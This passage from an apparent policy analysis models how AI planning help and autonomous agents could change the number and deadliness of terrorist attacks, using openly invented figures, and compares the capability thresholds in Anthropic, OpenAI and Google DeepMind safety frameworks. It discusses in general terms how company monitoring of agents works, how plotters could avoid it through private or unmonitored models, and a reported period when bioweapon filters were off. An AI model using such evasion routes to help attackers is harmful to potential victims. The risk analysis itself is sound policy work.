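A single average for H obscures how much attacks vary in severity. In *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* (2005), Aaron Clauset and Maxwell Young found that the severity of attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2004 follows a power law, a pattern in which larger events become rarer at a steady rate and no size is typical. The exponent was close to two, which means that attacks that kill at least 100 people are about a tenth as common as those that kill at least ten, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about a tenth as common as those that kill at least 100. Attacks that kill between 100 and 1,000 people would then cause about as many deaths in total as those that kill between ten and 100.

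In 2007 Clauset, Young and Kristian Gleditsch estimated that the exponent for deaths was closer to 2.4. With that exponent, attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times rarer, rather than ten times rarer as with an exponent of two, but the distribution still has a heavy tail. If better planning doubled the death toll of every attack, the number of attacks that killed at least 100 people would double with an exponent of two and rise about 2.6-fold with an exponent of 2.4.

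There is probably more room to improve the planning of these rare attacks, because they are more complicated and fewer people know how to plan them. But skill is also scarcer, and the police have more time to notice. The next table gives invented figures for the two kinds of attack.

| | Simple plots | Complex plots |
|---|---|---|
| Plots each year | 100 | 10 |
| Undetected (u) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Adequate plan (k) | 0.95 | 0.3 |
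| Execution (s) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Completed attacks each year | 38 | 0.06 |
| Deaths per attack | 2 | 500 |
| Expected deaths each year | 76 | 30 |
| Expected deaths with perfect planning | 80 | 100 |

Perfect planning would add four expected deaths a year from simple plots and 70 from complex ones. The second figure depends heavily on s, the share of plotters with a good plan who could carry it out. If s were only 1% for complex plots, perfect planning would add seven expected deaths a year from them instead of 70.

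Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has, because killing many people takes expertise that wanting to kill them doesn't. That fits the low values in the second column. But Klempner's "capability" includes both planning an attack and carrying it out, and a model that writes plans mainly helps with the planning. Most plotters will probably stay in the first column anyway because, as CSIS points out, vehicles, guns and ordinary bombs already spread fear and attract attention.

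We will learn only slowly from experience which of these matters more. On the table's figures, the share of years with no successful complex attack would be 94% without the model and 82% with it. Several such years in a row would be likely either way, even though the model would have more than tripled the risk.

Data on past attacks also leaves out kinds of attack that have never happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They borrow a model from insurance that estimates the number of events and the loss from each separately, then multiplies the expected number by the average loss to get the expected total. This works if the number of events and the loss from each are independent, which they would not be if elaborate planning made attacks rarer and deadlier.

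Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write detailed scenarios of unprecedented events and another, made up of insurance underwriters, to estimate their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism when they estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack for a federal programme. The probabilities would still be judgements, but someone would at least have considered the scenario.

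### When software does more of the work

In the calculations so far, execution depends on the plotter's own ability. Agents that complete long tasks would change that. Suppose a plan involves five tasks, each with an 83% chance of success, which gives an s of about 0.4. If an agent did two of the five without error, s would rise to about 0.58, and the 12.8 attacks in the first example would become about 18, which is more than perfect planning alone could produce.

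An agent could take over more of the work when more of it happens on a computer. Kempkey and colleagues note that agents in laboratories can already design experiments, run robotic equipment and use the results to improve the process. In cyber-attacks, agents can find weaknesses and break into systems with little human help. A physical attack is harder to hand over to an agent. Kempkey and colleagues consider agents least developed at the final stage, because they can't get through strong physical security or put a weapon in place by themselves.

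Models that control machines could narrow that gap. By 2025 some Ukrainian units had software that let one operator pick a target and a group of drones coordinate the strike among themselves. Kempkey and colleagues know of no drones that choose and attack targets in combat without any human input. They think human skill, which takes training to acquire, is what has spread so far from war zones to criminals and armed groups. Even so, drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. If software did more of the flying, a group could need fewer trained people, and part of s would depend on what the group could buy or download.

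Machines could also make attackers less likely to lose their nerve. If Collins is right that people find violence easier when they can avoid a confrontation, fewer attackers would turn back if a machine approached the target for them. The Sarajevo conspirator who pitied the archduke's wife might have been more willing to attack by pressing a button in another town.

Plotters who used agents would still risk detection, possibly more than without them, because each step an agent takes on a company's systems gives the company a chance to notice. If monitoring had a 5% chance of flagging each of 20 steps, it would flag 64% of such tasks at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The company could not monitor an agent running on the plotter's own computer.

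### Where developers set their thresholds

Companies' safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Companies don't usually calculate expected harm before they decide how strongly to protect a model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It reaches the second if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

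OpenAI calls its equivalent of the first threshold "High". A model reaches it if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The test in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) is whether a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

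| Developer | Who gets the help | Kind of harm | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Chemical or biological, potentially catastrophic | No year stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team | Chemical or biological, at least as bad as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known chemical or biological threats | Tools available in 2021 |
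| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, on a severe scale | No year stated |

A model could write an excellent plan for a shooting or a bombing without reaching any of these thresholds, because they concern other weapons and larger-scale harm. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, while OpenAI's definition refers to thousands. OpenAI says it handles lesser harms through its broader safety measures, and Anthropic says its usage policy covers other concerns. The companies forbid help with ordinary attacks, but these frameworks set no level of uplift at which such help would require stronger safeguards.

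There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there, because better planning probably adds little to simple attacks and a company that treated every form of violence as catastrophic would have less attention left for the worst. But a model used by many people could cause serious harm by making many attacks slightly deadlier. Kempkey and colleagues cite the Global Terrorism Index's finding that 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict, where attacks are roughly five to six times as deadly as elsewhere. Armed groups in those countries already have fighters and weapons. A threshold based only on whether a novice can make a biological weapon would not cover help that made such a group's usual attacks 10% deadlier.

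The choice of baseline also affects the estimate. If each company compared its new model with the best one already on sale, it could truthfully say that the new one added little. But five models in a row that each raised plotters' success rate by 10% over the last would raise it by 61% in all. OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 avoids this problem. However, it is less useful for estimating what would happen if OpenAI alone withheld a model, because plotters could now turn to other models that did not exist in 2021.

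Converting a threshold into expected harm is also difficult. Righetti concludes that the scenario with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion, would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. The deaths clearly reach the thousands, but the dollar figure is at or below the bottom of "hundreds of billions". The 12,000 is also an average over many years in which nothing happens and a few in which an epidemic might kill millions. It is unclear from OpenAI's definition whether such an average counts. Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm, so in principle applying it requires something like the whole calculation.

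These rules may soon change, for reasons unrelated to terrorist planning. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after a new model, Astra, came close to a critical threshold for cyber-attacks.

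### Which safeguards act on which factor

Most discussion of AI safeguards is about refusals and filters, which mainly affect planning. Several of the measures that affect other factors are outside AI companies' control.

| Factor | Measures that could reduce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead (a) | Replies that challenge violent ideas, ending fixated conversations | Nobody has measured the effect on real plotters |
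| Staying undetected (u) | Monitoring, reports to the police, tips from friends and family | False alarms, and no view of models that run privately |
| Adequate plan (k) | Refusals, filters, restricted access | Persistent users, and little headroom in simple attacks |
| Execution (s) | Limits on what agents may do, checks on dangerous purchases, guards | Many weapons are ordinary objects |
| Harm per attack (H) | Protection of crowded places, emergency medicine | Rare attacks can exceed any preparation |

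Anthropic's plans for the first chemical and biological threshold combine several of these, including filters called classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, special access for trusted users, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and investigators who look for misuse. The investigators affect u as well as k. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), they disrupted operations in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse, and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also describes both blocking and monitoring.

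An estimate that assumes a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests would be badly wrong for any group of users whose conversations don't go through the filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such gap in coverage, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and which Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report in August.

The invented example allows a rough comparison of refusals and monitoring. Suppose a model that gives everyone a perfect plan has raised attacks from 12.8 to 16. Refusals that worked every time would return the number to 12.8. Monitoring that cut the undetected share from 0.4 to 0.3 would lower it to 12 without any refusals, and both measures together would lower it to 9.6. But if half the plotters then moved to an unmonitored model that also wrote perfect plans, the total would return to 12.8, including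 eight attacks by those who had moved.
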